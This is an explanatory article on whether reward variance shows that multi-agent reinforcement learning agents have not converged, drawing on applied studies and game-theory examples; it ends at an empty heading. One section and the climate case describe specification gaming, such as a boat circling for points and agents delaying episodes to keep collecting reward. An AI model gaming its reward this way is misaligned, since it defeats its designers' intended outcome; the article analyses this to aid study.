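# Reward variance as a sign of unconverged agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

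## What reward variance measures and what it is taken to show

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Applications include teams of warehouse robots, automated trading, driving, and board and video games. At each step, every agent observes some or all of the environment and chooses an action. The combined actions change the environment, and each agent then receives a numerical reward. An agent's policy gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each situation. An episode runs from a starting state to an end point, such as checkmate or a time limit. An agent's return is its total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. The learning algorithm adjusts the policies over many episodes to increase returns.

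The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses a foraging game as its running example. Robots on a grid collect items. Each robot and item has a skill level, and a group of robots can lift an item only if they stand next to it and their levels add up to at least the item's level. The designer can, for example, use a shared reward, where all the robots receive +1 whenever any of them lifts an item, or individual rewards, where only the robots that did the lifting receive anything. Individual rewards give each robot a reason to reach low-level items before the others, but also to help lift high-level ones. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one agent's gain is the other's loss.

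What sets this kind of learning apart from the single-agent kind is non-stationarity: each agent's environment changes because the other agents are learning. From the standpoint of agent i, the others are part of the environment, and the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action a_i is

T_i(s′ | s, a_i) ∝ Σ T(s′ | s, a_i, a_−i) × Π π_j(a_j | s)

where T holds the rules of the game, the sum runs over everything the other agents might do (a_−i), and π_j(a_j | s) is the probability that agent j picks action a_j. The rules T stay fixed. The policies π_j shift whenever their owners learn, and T_i shifts with them, so an action that paid well last week may pay badly now. Albrecht and colleagues note that the conditions that guarantee convergence for a single learner usually do not suffice here, and that the known guarantees cover only restricted classes of games.

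Training also depends on chance in the initial policies, the exploratory actions and often the environment. A run is one complete training of the agents, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices. Two runs that differ only in the seed can end with different policies.

Researchers track training on a learning curve, a plot of return against training time, and many look at how much the curve fluctuates as well as how high it is. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that average rewards should be low and fluctuating early in training because the agents act at random. *Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which agents bid for contracts that insure insurers, has a table that lists the trend of the variance beside a column headed "Converged?". The version without a centralised critic (a component that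 judges actions during training with information from all the agents) has a final spread of 63.5, a "High/Flat" trend and a "No" for convergence. *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with RL explored socio-environmental simulations* (Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) also attributes the smaller spread of its longest runs to policy convergence.

### Three variances and how they add up

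"Reward variance" can mean at least three quantities. Across-run variance is how much average return varies between runs that differ only in their seed. Across-agent variance is how much average return varies between agents in the same run. Within-run variance is how much return varies between episodes of one run, either at one stage of training or over a moving window.

Suppose someone pools the episodes of many runs and computes a single variance for the lot. The law of total variance splits that figure into two parts:

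Var(R) = E[Var(R | run)] + Var(E[R | run])

The pooled variance is the average within-run variance plus the variance of the runs' averages. If four runs have constant returns of 2, 2, 4 and 4, no run varies and each run's average is 1 away from the overall mean of 3, so the pooled variance is 0 + 1 = 1. If four runs each average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the pooled variance is also 1, but it comes entirely from variation within runs (1 + 0).

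The pooled figure is the same in both cases, but the explanations differ. In the first, reward is constant within each run, and the seed determines whether it is 2 or 4, perhaps because the game has more than one equilibrium. In the second, the average reward is the same for every seed, so the variance must arise within the runs, from luck in the environment, policies that randomise on purpose, or policies that are still changing. More training might well reduce the variance in the second case. There is no obvious reason to expect it to do so in the first, unless the runs at 2 have only plateaued temporarily and would later improve.

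Within-run variance also has two parts. Over a long stretch of training, it includes both the scatter of episodes around the current average and the movement of that average. Only the movement is direct evidence that policies are changing in ways that affect the return. A raw plot shows both together, and smoothing helps to separate them. *Learning to Lead Themselves* plots a 100-episode moving average, which cuts the standard deviation of the scatter to a tenth if the episodes are independent and leaves slow drift nearly intact. *Margin Play* (2026), a six-agent simulation of oil policy in Brazil, uses a 200-episode window. Its curves level off after about 2,000 episodes and the variances shrink clearly beyond 4,000. The paper presents this check as a prerequisite for interpreting its results.

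A shaded band on a learning curve often shows another quantity, the spread of per-run averages. For one of their single-agent examples, Albrecht and colleagues train one hundred runs, average one hundred evaluation episodes in each, and shade the standard deviation of those hundred averages. The variance of averages over n episodes is the true variance between runs plus the within-run variance divided by n, so within-run variance adds little when n is one hundred. It adds much more when n is small. With a single episode from each run of the second group above, the results would vary between runs even though the runs do not differ. Plotting choices can also distort the band. *EPO* (2025), on training language-model agents, shrinks the plotted variance by a factor of 0.8 for visual clarity.

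Reward variance across agents is zero by construction when all agents share one reward, but otherwise it can easily be mistaken for variance between runs. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) simulates four countries that negotiate over emissions and, for one setting, gives the range of results over three runs. Individual rewards range from −54.07 to −50.35, a width of 3.72. The four countries' summed reward ranges from −210.33 to −206.01, a width of 4.32, or only 1.08 per country. Most of the spread in individual rewards is therefore between countries in the same run and does not show instability across seeds.

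### Three senses of "converged"

"Converged" also has several meanings. It can mean that a system's returns have levelled off, that its policies have stopped changing, or that its policies are in equilibrium, so that no agent could gain by changing its own policy alone.

*EPO* uses "converged" to describe a plateau in performance. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, success rates flatten after training step 125, and the "converged" success rate is the average from then on over three seeds. *SoK* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, applies the term to the policy itself, which should end training as a stable strategy, "even if sub-optimal". It argues that nobody can determine whether the policy converged without a record of rewards or performance during training. Requiring that record is reasonable as a minimum, but it means judging whether the policy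 is stable from its returns.

Game theorists usually have the third sense in mind. The main theoretical criterion in the textbook by Albrecht and colleagues is that the joint policy π^z, the policies of all agents after z episodes of data, approaches a solution π* of the game, such as an equilibrium, as z goes to infinity. A weaker criterion requires only that each agent's expected return approach its expected return under π*. Checking either is often impractical in complex games, so researchers watch the returns instead, but Albrecht and colleagues point out that returns may settle while the joint policy satisfies none of the formal criteria.

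Small cases show how far the senses come apart:

- **Level returns, changing policies.** Two agents that train against each other in a zero-sum game can improve together. Albrecht and colleagues plot such a pair: each could beat an untrained opponent, but neither prevails over the other, and the curves do not reveal that anyone has learned anything.
- **Fixed policies, no equilibrium.** If two players of rock-paper-scissors both always choose rock, every game is a draw and the variance of returns is zero. Either player could win every game by switching to paper.
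- **Equilibrium, varying returns.** If both players choose each move with probability one third, neither can do better by changing alone. Each still wins, draws and loses a third of the time, and with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1 the variance of returns stays at 2/3 for ever.

An agent's best-response gap is the amount it could gain by switching to its best policy while the others keep theirs. In the four-country simulation, each country receives −47.71 when all make equal efforts to cut emissions. When one country reduces its effort, it receives −47.42 and the other three receive −48.12. Its gap under equal effort is therefore at least 0.29, so equal effort is not an equilibrium, although it leaves every country better off than the policies the agents learned.

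Convergence in any of these senses does not mean that the agents do well. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) proves this for a small game in which two agents can stay put for a safe reward of 1 or leave together for a state with a higher reward. An agent that leaves alone receives nothing while it waits. If each leaves with a small probability p, the expected loss from leaving alone is proportional to p, while the expected gain from leaving together is proportional to p². Near p = 0 the loss outweighs the gain, so gradient learning pushes both probabilities to zero and the agents settle permanently on the worse outcome. *ARMS* (2026) describes a similar problem in practice. With too little exploration, agents that keep adapting to one another fall into repetitive movements and "stable but suboptimal coordination patterns", and a reward signal learned only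 from those movements then helps to keep them there.

### Gaming is not the same as erratic behaviour

Settled agents can still fail to do what their designer intended, either through poor coordination or through specification gaming, also known as reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the latter as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat in a racing game earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

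In both cases, the failure comes from a gap between the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, and the intended outcome, which the designer wants. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one would miss. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of unexpected solutions from across machine learning and argue that large pretrained models have not removed these failures and can make them worse.

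A gaming agent has learned the wrong behavior, often well, while an erratic agent may have learned very little. *SoK* is referring to erratic agents when it warns that policies that have not converged behave unpredictably, especially in rare situations. An observer who sees only that the robots are not doing their job could confuse the two problems, but they need different fixes. More training may cure an erratic agent, but it may also make a gaming agent better at gaming.

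Whether policies have stopped changing and whether the behaviour is what the designer intended are separate matters, and they combine in four ways:

| | Intended behaviour | Unintended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Converged** | The agents do the task, and their policies no longer change | The agents have settled on a loophole or a poor routine |
| **Unconverged** | The agents already do the task while their policies still shift | The agents act erratically, or are still learning to use a loophole |

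Reward variance could at best help to show whether agents have converged, not whether they achieve the intended outcome. The return is a sum of proxy rewards, and it reflects the intended outcome only as far as the designer managed to write that outcome into the reward. Some researchers nonetheless use variance to judge the outcome, and they treat persistent variance as a good sign, though it would count against the reinsurance bidders. *MAC-AMP* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating agents that designs antimicrobial peptides, takes the fact that the variance of the system's total reward "does not collapse" as a sign that no single objective is being exploited.

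### The inference, step by step

Written out, the reasoning from varying rewards to unsettled agents runs as follows.

1. Agents that have not settled act partly at random and keep changing their policies, and each change disturbs the other agents.
2. Random action and changing policies make returns vary widely.
3. Nothing else in the system makes returns vary as widely, so agents whose policies have settled have steady returns.
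4. The returns of these agents vary widely.
5. Therefore their policies have not settled.
6. Therefore the agents lack structured behaviour, and longer training, tighter constraints, or a different algorithm or reward would supply it.

The argument depends most on step 3. Steps 1 and 2 explain why unsettled agents would produce a wide spread, but the conclusion in step 5 requires that settled agents would not. Rock-paper-scissors at equilibrium is a counterexample to step 3 as a universal rule, and applied work gives less artificial reasons to doubt it. *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* (2026) compares four reward designs for a team of different kinds of robots. The design with the highest rewards shows "evidence of convergence, although with noticeably higher variance". The study concludes that another design did not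 converge, but it bases this on policy entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, which stayed high throughout training.

Steady returns do not show that agents have finished learning, although steps 1 and 2 would support that opposite inference. In the reinsurance study, agents that bid at random never learn, yet their returns have a spread of 25.4, well under half that of the unconverged learners. *Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* rightly treats this low variance as uninformative. The random bidders count as converged only in the minimal sense that their policies do not change. Those policies have no meaningful structure, so the move from step 5 to step 6 needs separate support.

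Step 3 is fairer if it treats a wide spread as evidence that a system is unconverged, since few practitioners would defend it as a law. The strength of that evidence depends on how often unconverged systems show such a spread, divided by how often converged ones do. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of unconverged systems and 45 per cent of converged ones vary widely. A wide spread then doubles the odds that a system is unconverged, which takes someone who began at even odds to about 67 per cent. In a game where converged systems vary widely just as often as unconverged ones, the spread adds no evidence. The remedies in step 6 also depend on the source of the variance, because variance from dice in the environment can remain however long training continues.

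## Applied studies that read variance as unfinished learning

How strongly high variance suggests unfinished learning depends on which variance the researchers measured and what else differed between the systems they compared. Three studies of multi-agent systems and one case study of a single learner use four different measures to help judge whether training has finished.

| Setting | Spread measured | Number of runs | Conclusion drawn |
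|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | Standard deviation of the success rate across runs | Six, but two in the longer experiments | The longer experiments have smaller spreads because the policies converged |
| Reinsurance bidding | Standard deviation of reward across episodes | Five in the main experiments | Agents with a spread of 8.7 converged and agents with a spread of 63.5 did not |
| Oil policy in Brazil | Rolling standard deviation of each agent's return over 500 episodes | Not given | Agents converged in all six scenarios |
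| Network defence (one learner) | 95 per cent confidence interval around the mean reward | 20 for each setting | Two of four settings converged |

### Climate policy

Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained agents to steer a small model of the world's climate and economy. The journal version, by Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), *Crafting desirable climate trajectories with reinforcement learning explored socio-environmental simulations*, gives the model as three equations:

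dA/dt = E − A/τ_A

dY/dt = βY − θAY

dS/dt = R − S/τ_S

A is the excess carbon in the atmosphere, Y is economic output and S is the stock of knowledge about renewable energy. Emissions E add carbon, some of which decays naturally. Output grows by 3 per cent per period, minus the damage from carbon. Producing renewable energy R adds to knowledge, which otherwise fades. If nobody intervenes, the model moves from roughly today's conditions to a stagnant economy that runs entirely on fossil fuels. The agents succeed if they steer it towards a state with no excess carbon and unlimited growth in output and knowledge. Each episode starts at a slightly different point close to the model's limits on carbon and output.

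Rudd-Jones and colleagues report success rates with spreads across runs, which they call standard deviations, and attribute the smaller spreads to convergence. A single agent succeeded in 87.740 per cent of episodes after 120 million training steps, with a spread of 8.225 percentage points. Six agents reached 90.935 per cent after 300 million steps, with a spread of 0.010, and eight agents reached 90.143 per cent, with a spread of 0.035.

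That explanation is plausible, since a run that stops too early may not have learned to reach the goal. But the comparison changes both the number of agents and the length of training. Separating their effects would require comparing these results with those of one agent trained for 300 million steps, or six trained for 120 million. It is also unclear whether adding agents would increase or reduce the spread. More agents make the environment less stationary, which should increase it. But if six agents share control of one climate, a mistake by any of them may matter less than a mistake by a lone agent, so the spread could shrink even if no agent had learned more.

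The longer experiments also used only two seeds instead of the usual six, and two runs can easily miss an occasional failure. If five of the six single-agent runs had succeeded 91.1 per cent of the time and the sixth only 71.0 per cent, their mean would be 87.7 and their standard deviation 8.2, as reported. Those five runs would already be doing as well as the teams of six and eight. The actual individual results may have been quite different, but the example shows that one bad run is enough to produce the whole difference.

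If one run in six failed like this regardless of training length, two runs would both avoid failure 69 per cent of the time, and the four runs behind the six-agent and eight-agent figures would all avoid it 48 per cent of the time. The small spreads in those two experiments are therefore weak evidence that longer training prevents failures. In another part of the study, agents that trained for 600 million steps reached success rates of 93.007 and 94.121 per cent, with spreads of 0.054 and 0.067. If those experiments also used two seeds each, all eight long runs would avoid failure by chance about 23 per cent of the time at the same failure rate. The results would then favour the convergence explanation over a constant failure rate by about four to one, provided the experiments don't differ in other important ways.

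The higher success rates after 600 million steps also raise doubt about whether the runs that stopped at 300 million had converged. The comparison is loose because the two parts of the study address different questions, but it suggests that a spread as small as 0.010 can appear while agents can still improve. Runs that improve at the same pace will have similar results throughout training, even before they converge.

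The figures describe only variance across runs. The outcome of an individual episode remains quite uncertain. If success is scored 1 and failure 0, the standard deviation at a success rate of p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.33 for the single agent and 0.29 for the team of six. The spread across episodes hardly changed, even though the spread across runs fell by a factor of about 800. Single-episode results would therefore have shown almost no sign of the convergence that Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe.

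The study also ran into specification gaming. Agents could earn more by delaying the end of an episode than by reaching the goal, because they kept collecting rewards for as long as the episode lasted. Rudd-Jones and colleagues used discounting against this, with a discount factor γ of 0.99, so that each step of delay makes later rewards worth 1 per cent less. A simplified case shows how this works. If an agent receives r for every step and a bonus B on arrival, arriving now is worth B and arriving one step later is worth r + γB. Delay therefore pays whenever

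r > (1 − γ)B

Without discounting (γ = 1), any positive per-step reward r makes delay worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, delay is no longer worthwhile once the arrival bonus is at least 100r. Discounting helps only if the bonus is large enough, and it doesn't make the reward a better description of the goal.

Agents that had all learned to delay could have high, steady returns, so a reward curve might suggest that training had gone well. The success rate is a better guide because it measures how often the agents reach the goal. It also showed that agents with opposing reward functions rarely reached a desirable future, a problem that longer training may not solve. To understand those failures, Rudd-Jones and colleagues mapped the states in which the policies were most uncertain.

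### Reinsurance bidding

In *Dynamic Reinsurance Treaty Bidding via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ten agents compete to insure an insurer. Each episode offers one contract. The agents bid a price and terms, and the insurer chooses a winner by a score that includes random noise and favours the company that held the contract before. The simulation then draws the claims, most of them small and frequent but a few of them catastrophic. Each agent's reward is

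profit − λ × CVaR + a bonus for efficiency

where CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases and λ sets how much the agent should care about it.

After 10,000 episodes, the full method has a final spread of 8.7, against 63.5 without the centralised critic and 25.4 for random bidding. The table heading labels these figures standard deviations, but the text calls 8.7 a variance. The heading is probably right, because the text also puts the full method's variance below 100 by the end of training, which fits a standard deviation of 8.7 (a variance of about 76). However, the text describes the random bidders' variance as low throughout, and a standard deviation of 25.4 would make it 645, more than eight times the trained agents' final variance. The three rank in the same order either way, but removing the critic multiplies the variance by 53 if the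 figures are standard deviations and by only 7 if they are variances.

This comparison is better controlled than the climate study's because all three groups bid in the same market. Random claims and the insurer's noisy choices affect every group, so the gap between 8.7 and 63.5 must come largely from how the agents bid. There is also good reason to expect unsettled policies without the critic, which helps an agent tell a good bid from a lucky one. Without it, updates are noisier and policies may keep moving back and forth. The study reports that these agents' policies oscillate frequently, which would be more direct evidence than the spread of their rewards, but it gives no measurements of the oscillations.

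The gap could also arise from fixed differences in behaviour. The reward penalises large losses, so an agent that learns its task well will tend to avoid risky contracts, and its rewards will vary less. The study itself finds lower variance among agents with a higher λ. A fall in variance during training may therefore show that agents are becoming more cautious, but it does not prove that their policies have stopped changing. Agents without the critic might have settled on riskier bids. Measuring the bids over time could distinguish these possibilities.

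The random bidders make it even harder to read the final figures as a scale of convergence. Their spread is about three times that of the full method. A cut-off of 40 would class them as converged alongside the fully trained agents, although they have learned nothing, while a cut-off of 15 would class them as unconverged, although their policy is fixed. The study avoids both mistakes by entering "N/A" under convergence. Its authors could do this because they had programmed the agents to bid at random, which they could not have learned from the rewards alone.

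Variance across runs separates trained agents from random bidders even less well. In the main experiment, the trained agents' average reward settles at about 310, with a standard deviation of 7.3 over five seeds (a later passage gives 322.5 and 5.4). The random bidders stay at 10, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The two groups are about equally steady across runs, but the trained agents' average reward is some thirty times higher.

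### Oil policy in Brazil

*Margin Play* trains six agents, representing the federal government, the state of Maranhão, the oil company, two regulators and the local communities, for 10,000 episodes in each of six scenarios. Throughout each run, it plots the standard deviation of each agent's last 500 returns on a logarithmic scale. By the end of training, the values lie between 0.001 and 0.1 in all scenarios. The paper cites this, together with the levelling of the average returns, as evidence of convergence.

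A rolling standard deviation puts an upper bound on how much average returns could still be drifting. If returns drift steadily by a total of D over the window, the drift alone produces a standard deviation of D/√12, or about 0.29D. A value of 0.001 therefore allows a drift of at most 0.0035 over 500 episodes, which is negligible, but a value of 0.1 allows 0.35. That would be a large change for the agent that represents the communities. It is more than half the difference between the agent's average return in the reference scenario (3.08) and under the package of reforms that the study favours (3.73). The check is therefore convincing for values near 0.001 but much less so for values near 0.1.

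The measure also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying an agent's rewards by ten multiplies its rolling standard deviation by ten, even if it behaves as before. *Margin Play* recognises this when it attributes the larger residual noise of two agents in the optimistic scenario to the size of their returns. One of them, the petroleum agency, has a final return of 145.9 in that scenario and 7.5 in the reference scenario. Yet the study describes scenarios with less economic activity as having reached "deeper convergence", which may only mean that less money was at stake. Dividing each standard deviation by the typical size of the agent's return would make the comparison fairer, except where that return is close to zero, as the oil company's is in several scenarios.

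Slow cycles are another difficulty. For the last 1,000 episodes, *Margin Play* distinguishes agents whose returns are almost constant from agents whose returns are spread out by slow swings, and it treats both as kinds of equilibrium. But the swings could equally mean that the agents are still reacting to one another, and a 500-episode window is poorly suited to finding out. If a cycle takes 5,000 episodes, the standard deviation within the window is at most about a quarter of that over the full cycle. The study also reports no test of whether any agent could gain by changing its policy.

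Steady returns in training do not guarantee the same results afterwards. Under the reform package, the study's index of regional welfare settles above 2.10 during training but is 1.969 when the trained agents act without randomness. This gap of at least 0.13 is larger than any difference between the other five scenarios, which score from 1.676 to 1.787. Since the study does not report how many times it repeated each scenario, its rolling spread cannot show whether training with another seed would have led to the same outcome.

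### How often researchers demonstrate convergence

These studies at least present evidence that readers can examine. Many others do not, according to *SoK*, which looked for eleven common mistakes in applications of deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) to cybersecurity. *SoK* started with 1,603 papers and kept 66, published between 2018 and 2025, that met its standards for relevance and for venue or citations. Two reviewers assessed each paper separately, settled disagreements by discussion, and chose the more lenient verdict when the evidence was ambiguous.

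Of the 66 papers reviewed, 19 demonstrated convergence, 19 did so partly and 28 did not. Failing to demonstrate it fully was the most common of the eleven mistakes, at 71 per cent. Twenty-two papers analysed variance over several training runs, 6 did so partly and 38 did not. At least 38 papers therefore had no across-run variance from which anyone could have judged convergence, correctly or not.

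The counts cover only what papers report. An agent may have converged even if the study never shows a training curve, so the counts do not establish that 71 per cent of the agents were unfinished. The review also excluded multi-agent systems because they need a separate analysis. Reporting in studies of those systems could be better or worse, but demonstrating convergence is certainly no easier when several agents learn at once.

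*SoK* illustrates good practice with a case study in which one agent defends a simulated network of 13 computers against an attacker. The authors trained the agent 20 times under each of four settings, which differed in details of the learning algorithm. After 2.5 million steps, the learning curves for two settings had levelled off with narrow confidence intervals, so the authors judged them relatively converged. The other two had wider intervals and were still improving.

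In this example, variance adds little to the diagnosis, because the rising curve already shows that training is unfinished. Variance would be more informative if the average were level and the interval wide, which could mean either that some runs are unfinished or that all of them have converged, but to different outcomes. None of the four settings is described that way. The width of the interval also depends on the number of runs. For the same standard deviation, an interval from 5 runs is about 2.7 times as wide as one from 20, so results that look unsettled in a small study might look settled in a larger one.

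### Judging without a known answer

None of these studies tests its diagnosis on agents known from other evidence to have converged or not. They can show that returns became steadier during training, or that one method gave steadier returns than another in the same environment. They do not show how often converged agents also have widely varying returns, so it is unknown how strongly high variance indicates unfinished learning.

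Researchers also interpret high variance differently depending on how well the agents perform. They count it against the reinsurance agents that lack a centralised critic, but *Safe Heterogeneous Multi-Agent RL with Communication Regularization for Coordinated Target Acquisition* rates its best-rewarded design favourably despite high variance, and *MAC-AMP* even treats it as a good sign. Each judgement may be right, but variance is not independent evidence if its interpretation depends on the agents' results.

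*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) shows why convergence should be checked separately from variance. It studies a task in which agents benefit from help that they do not see others give, and compares four versions of a learning method. Judged by success rate, all four converged, each to a fairly high level, but the variance of the group's success differed markedly. It was high, with steep spikes, for the standard version and lowest for a version that corrects for the effect of an agent's own learning.

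Some studies judge convergence without using variance. *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Zonal Ancillary Markets* (2025) simulates electricity producers that bid to supply services that keep the grid stable. With four or eight producers learning at once, it judges convergence by whether each one's average reward per episode levels off. In the eight-producer case, every producer's average does. The study can then compare the results with classical solutions of the market, which provide something closer to a known answer. A match would be stronger evidence that the final outcome is correct than that reward curves are a reliable way to recognise it.

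*Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) applies a variance test to the probabilities that agents assign to their actions. It runs a learning algorithm for 4,000 steps and counts the run as converged only if, over the last 300 steps, the average variance of those probabilities is below 0.01 and none of them varies by more than 0.001 per cent of its maximum. The second condition is far stricter, since a probability could change by several percentage points and still satisfy the first. Random bidders would correctly pass this test because their policies have stopped changing, whereas a cut-off on rewards could misjudge them.

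## What the theory of learning in games predicts about variance

The applied studies could not check their diagnoses against a known answer. In a game with two players and two actions each, a few lines of algebra give the equilibrium, the variance of rewards and the path that a simple learning rule takes. As in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, rewards can vary widely at equilibrium, and average rewards can stay flat even when policies never stop changing.

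### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 from the other, the mismatcher, if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities that the matcher and the mismatcher choose heads, and write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. Both x and y then run from −1 (always tails) through 0 (even odds) to 1 (always heads), and the matcher's expected reward is xy. The reward is always 1 or −1, so its square is always 1, and the variance of one round is

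Var(R) = E[R²] − (E[R])² = 1 − x²y²

The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both players randomise evenly. The variance there is 1, the highest value it can take in this game. If both players always choose heads, the variance is 0, but the mismatcher loses every round and could win every round by switching to tails.

The best-response gaps are |y| − xy for the matcher and |x| + xy for the mismatcher. The table gives the larger of the two for several pairs of policies.

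| Policies | Matcher's expected reward | Variance of one round | Larger best-response gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose heads half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Matcher half the time, mismatcher always | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both choose heads three-quarters of the time | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Both always choose heads | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last pair has the lowest variance but is the furthest from equilibrium, so low variance is not a reliable sign of equilibrium. Averaging rewards over many rounds does not identify the equilibrium either, because the first two pairs have the same expected reward but only one is an equilibrium.

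### Policies that circle the equilibrium

Suppose that each player gradually shifts towards whichever action is doing better. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, describes this with equations in which the probability of an action grows at a rate equal to its expected reward minus the player's current average reward. The model is relevant to learning agents because several simple learning rules follow these equations when their steps are very small, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning.

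For the matcher, heads earns y on average and tails earns −y. For the mismatcher, heads earns −x and tails earns x. Putting these into the replicator equation gives

dx/dt = (1 − x²)y

dy/dt = −(1 − y²)x

If the mismatcher favours heads, the matcher drifts towards heads. The mismatcher then drifts towards tails, the matcher follows, and so on. To find out whether this chase ever ends, take the rates of change of two logarithms:

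d/dt ln(1 − x²) = −2xy

d/dt ln(1 − y²) = 2xy

They add up to zero, so the product (1 − x²)(1 − y²) never changes. It equals 1 at equilibrium and 0 when either player always makes the same choice. Each value in between corresponds to a closed loop around the equilibrium. Players stay on the loop where they start, so they neither converge to the equilibrium nor spiral away from it.

Under the same equations, x returns to its starting value after one complete loop, so the net change in ln(1 − x²) is zero, and so is the average of xy. The matcher's average reward over the loop is therefore 0. Since the squared reward is always 1, the variance across all rounds in the loop is 1. Both values are the same at equilibrium, so the mean and variance over a full loop cannot distinguish players who have settled from players who are still cycling.

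The order of wins and losses does differ. Suppose the matcher starts by choosing heads 90 per cent of the time against a mismatcher who chooses heads and tails equally often. The matcher's expected reward then swings between 0.4 and −0.4 as the policies cycle. A moving average over a small part of a cycle would show these swings, but an average over many cycles would be almost flat.

Garrido-Merchán makes a similar argument with rock-paper-scissors. In this version, members of a single population play one another, so both sides always use the same policy and the expected reward is exactly zero. The dynamics conserve the product of the three probabilities. In a simulation that started from probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the product was 0.0350 at first and 0.034995 after 50,000 small steps. The policy was still circling, although a plot of average return would have been a flat line. Garrido-Merchán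 concludes that a flat learning curve is adequate evidence of convergence for a single learner but is compatible with a limit cycle when several agents learn at once. (Strictly, a limit cycle attracts nearby paths, whereas here the starting point determines the loop, but the curve is equally flat in both cases.)

The argument is strongest when symmetry fixes the return, as it does here, because no choice of smoothing window can then reveal the cycle.

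### Finite steps and averages

Real algorithms take steps of finite size, which can turn closed loops into outward spirals. Garrido-Merchán runs multiplicative weights, a rule that bases each action's probability on its accumulated payoff, on two-player rock-paper-scissors. Over 2,000 steps, the policies' distance from equilibrium, measured by KL divergence, rises from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first player's probability of choosing rock falls from 0.4 to 0.138. The return is only approximately zero, although the monograph describes it as exactly zero throughout. The players' slightly different starting policies give the first player an expected reward of −0.0125, and the swings in expected reward can grow as the policies move outwards.

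In matching pennies, as the policies spiral outward, they spend more time near the corners, where both players are almost certain to make a particular choice. The one-round variance then stays close to zero for long stretches, until one player switches and the winner becomes the loser. A rolling standard deviation with a short window could therefore fall steadily while the players move away from equilibrium.

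More training can move players further from equilibrium. In a simplified game with rewards of xy and −xy and no limits on x and y, simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 increase the players' distance from the equilibrium at x = y = 0 from 1.41 to 3.83 in 200 steps. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but do not reverse it. Extragradient, which takes a trial step and uses the gradient found there, reduces the distance to 0.52 instead. Whether policies settle can therefore depend on the learning rule as much as on the game or the length of training.

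The average of all past policies is often closer to equilibrium than the latest policy. In fictitious play, each player plays the best response to how often the other has chosen each action so far. On matching pennies, Garrido-Merchán finds that both players have chosen heads 50.25 per cent of the time after 20,000 steps, very close to the equilibrium of 50 per cent. Yet the policy at every step, including the final one that researchers would normally save and use, chooses heads or tails with certainty, so an opponent who knew it could win every round.

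### Runs that settle on different outcomes

Across-run variance can also persist because a game has more than one equilibrium. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. If both choose stag, each receives 4. A hunter who chooses hare always receives 3, and a hunter who chooses stag alone receives 1. Both choosing stag is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing hare.

If the partner chooses stag with probability q, stag earns 4q + (1 − q) on average and hare earns 3. Stag is better only if q is above 2/3. When both hunters start with the same q, replicator dynamics gives

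dq/dt = q(1 − q)(3q − 2)

Runs that start above 2/3 end with both hunting stag, and runs that start below it end with both hunting hare. Suppose that the seeds spread the starting q evenly between 0 and 1. A third of the runs then end at 4 and two-thirds at 3. Splitting the variance of one hunter's reward into its two parts gives:

| | Within runs | Between runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
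| After every run has converged | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The total variance falls because the hunters stop randomising, but the variance between runs rises because learning drives the runs towards different outcomes. The spread across seeds alone would suggest that the system had become less settled, although every run is now at an equilibrium. Further training would not reduce this spread as long as the hunters no longer experiment.

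If the agents do keep experimenting, the runs may eventually agree, but not necessarily on the better outcome. Garrido-Merchán analyses log-linear learning, in which one hunter at a time reconsiders and usually picks the more rewarding action. When noise is high, both hunt stag 26 per cent of the time and both hunt hare 43 per cent of the time. When noise is very low, both hunt hare 99.995 per cent of the time. Hare is the safer choice because a partner's mistake lowers a stag hunter's payoff by 3 but doesn't affect a hare hunter's.

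That result describes the very long run. At the same low level of noise, a hunter whose partner is also hunting stag switches to hare about once in 22,000 revisions, and about half of those switches lead the partner to switch too. Of the runs that start on stag, about 80 per cent would still be on stag after 10,000 revisions, but almost none after a million. Longer training would therefore remove the variance between runs, as the usual advice predicts, but it would do so by moving nearly every pair to hare, where both hunters are worse off.

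According to Garrido-Merchán, solving this problem requires a method designed to favour the better equilibrium, for example by making agents forgive a partner's early mistakes. More samples, larger networks and better learning rates do not solve it.

### Agents that settle into different roles

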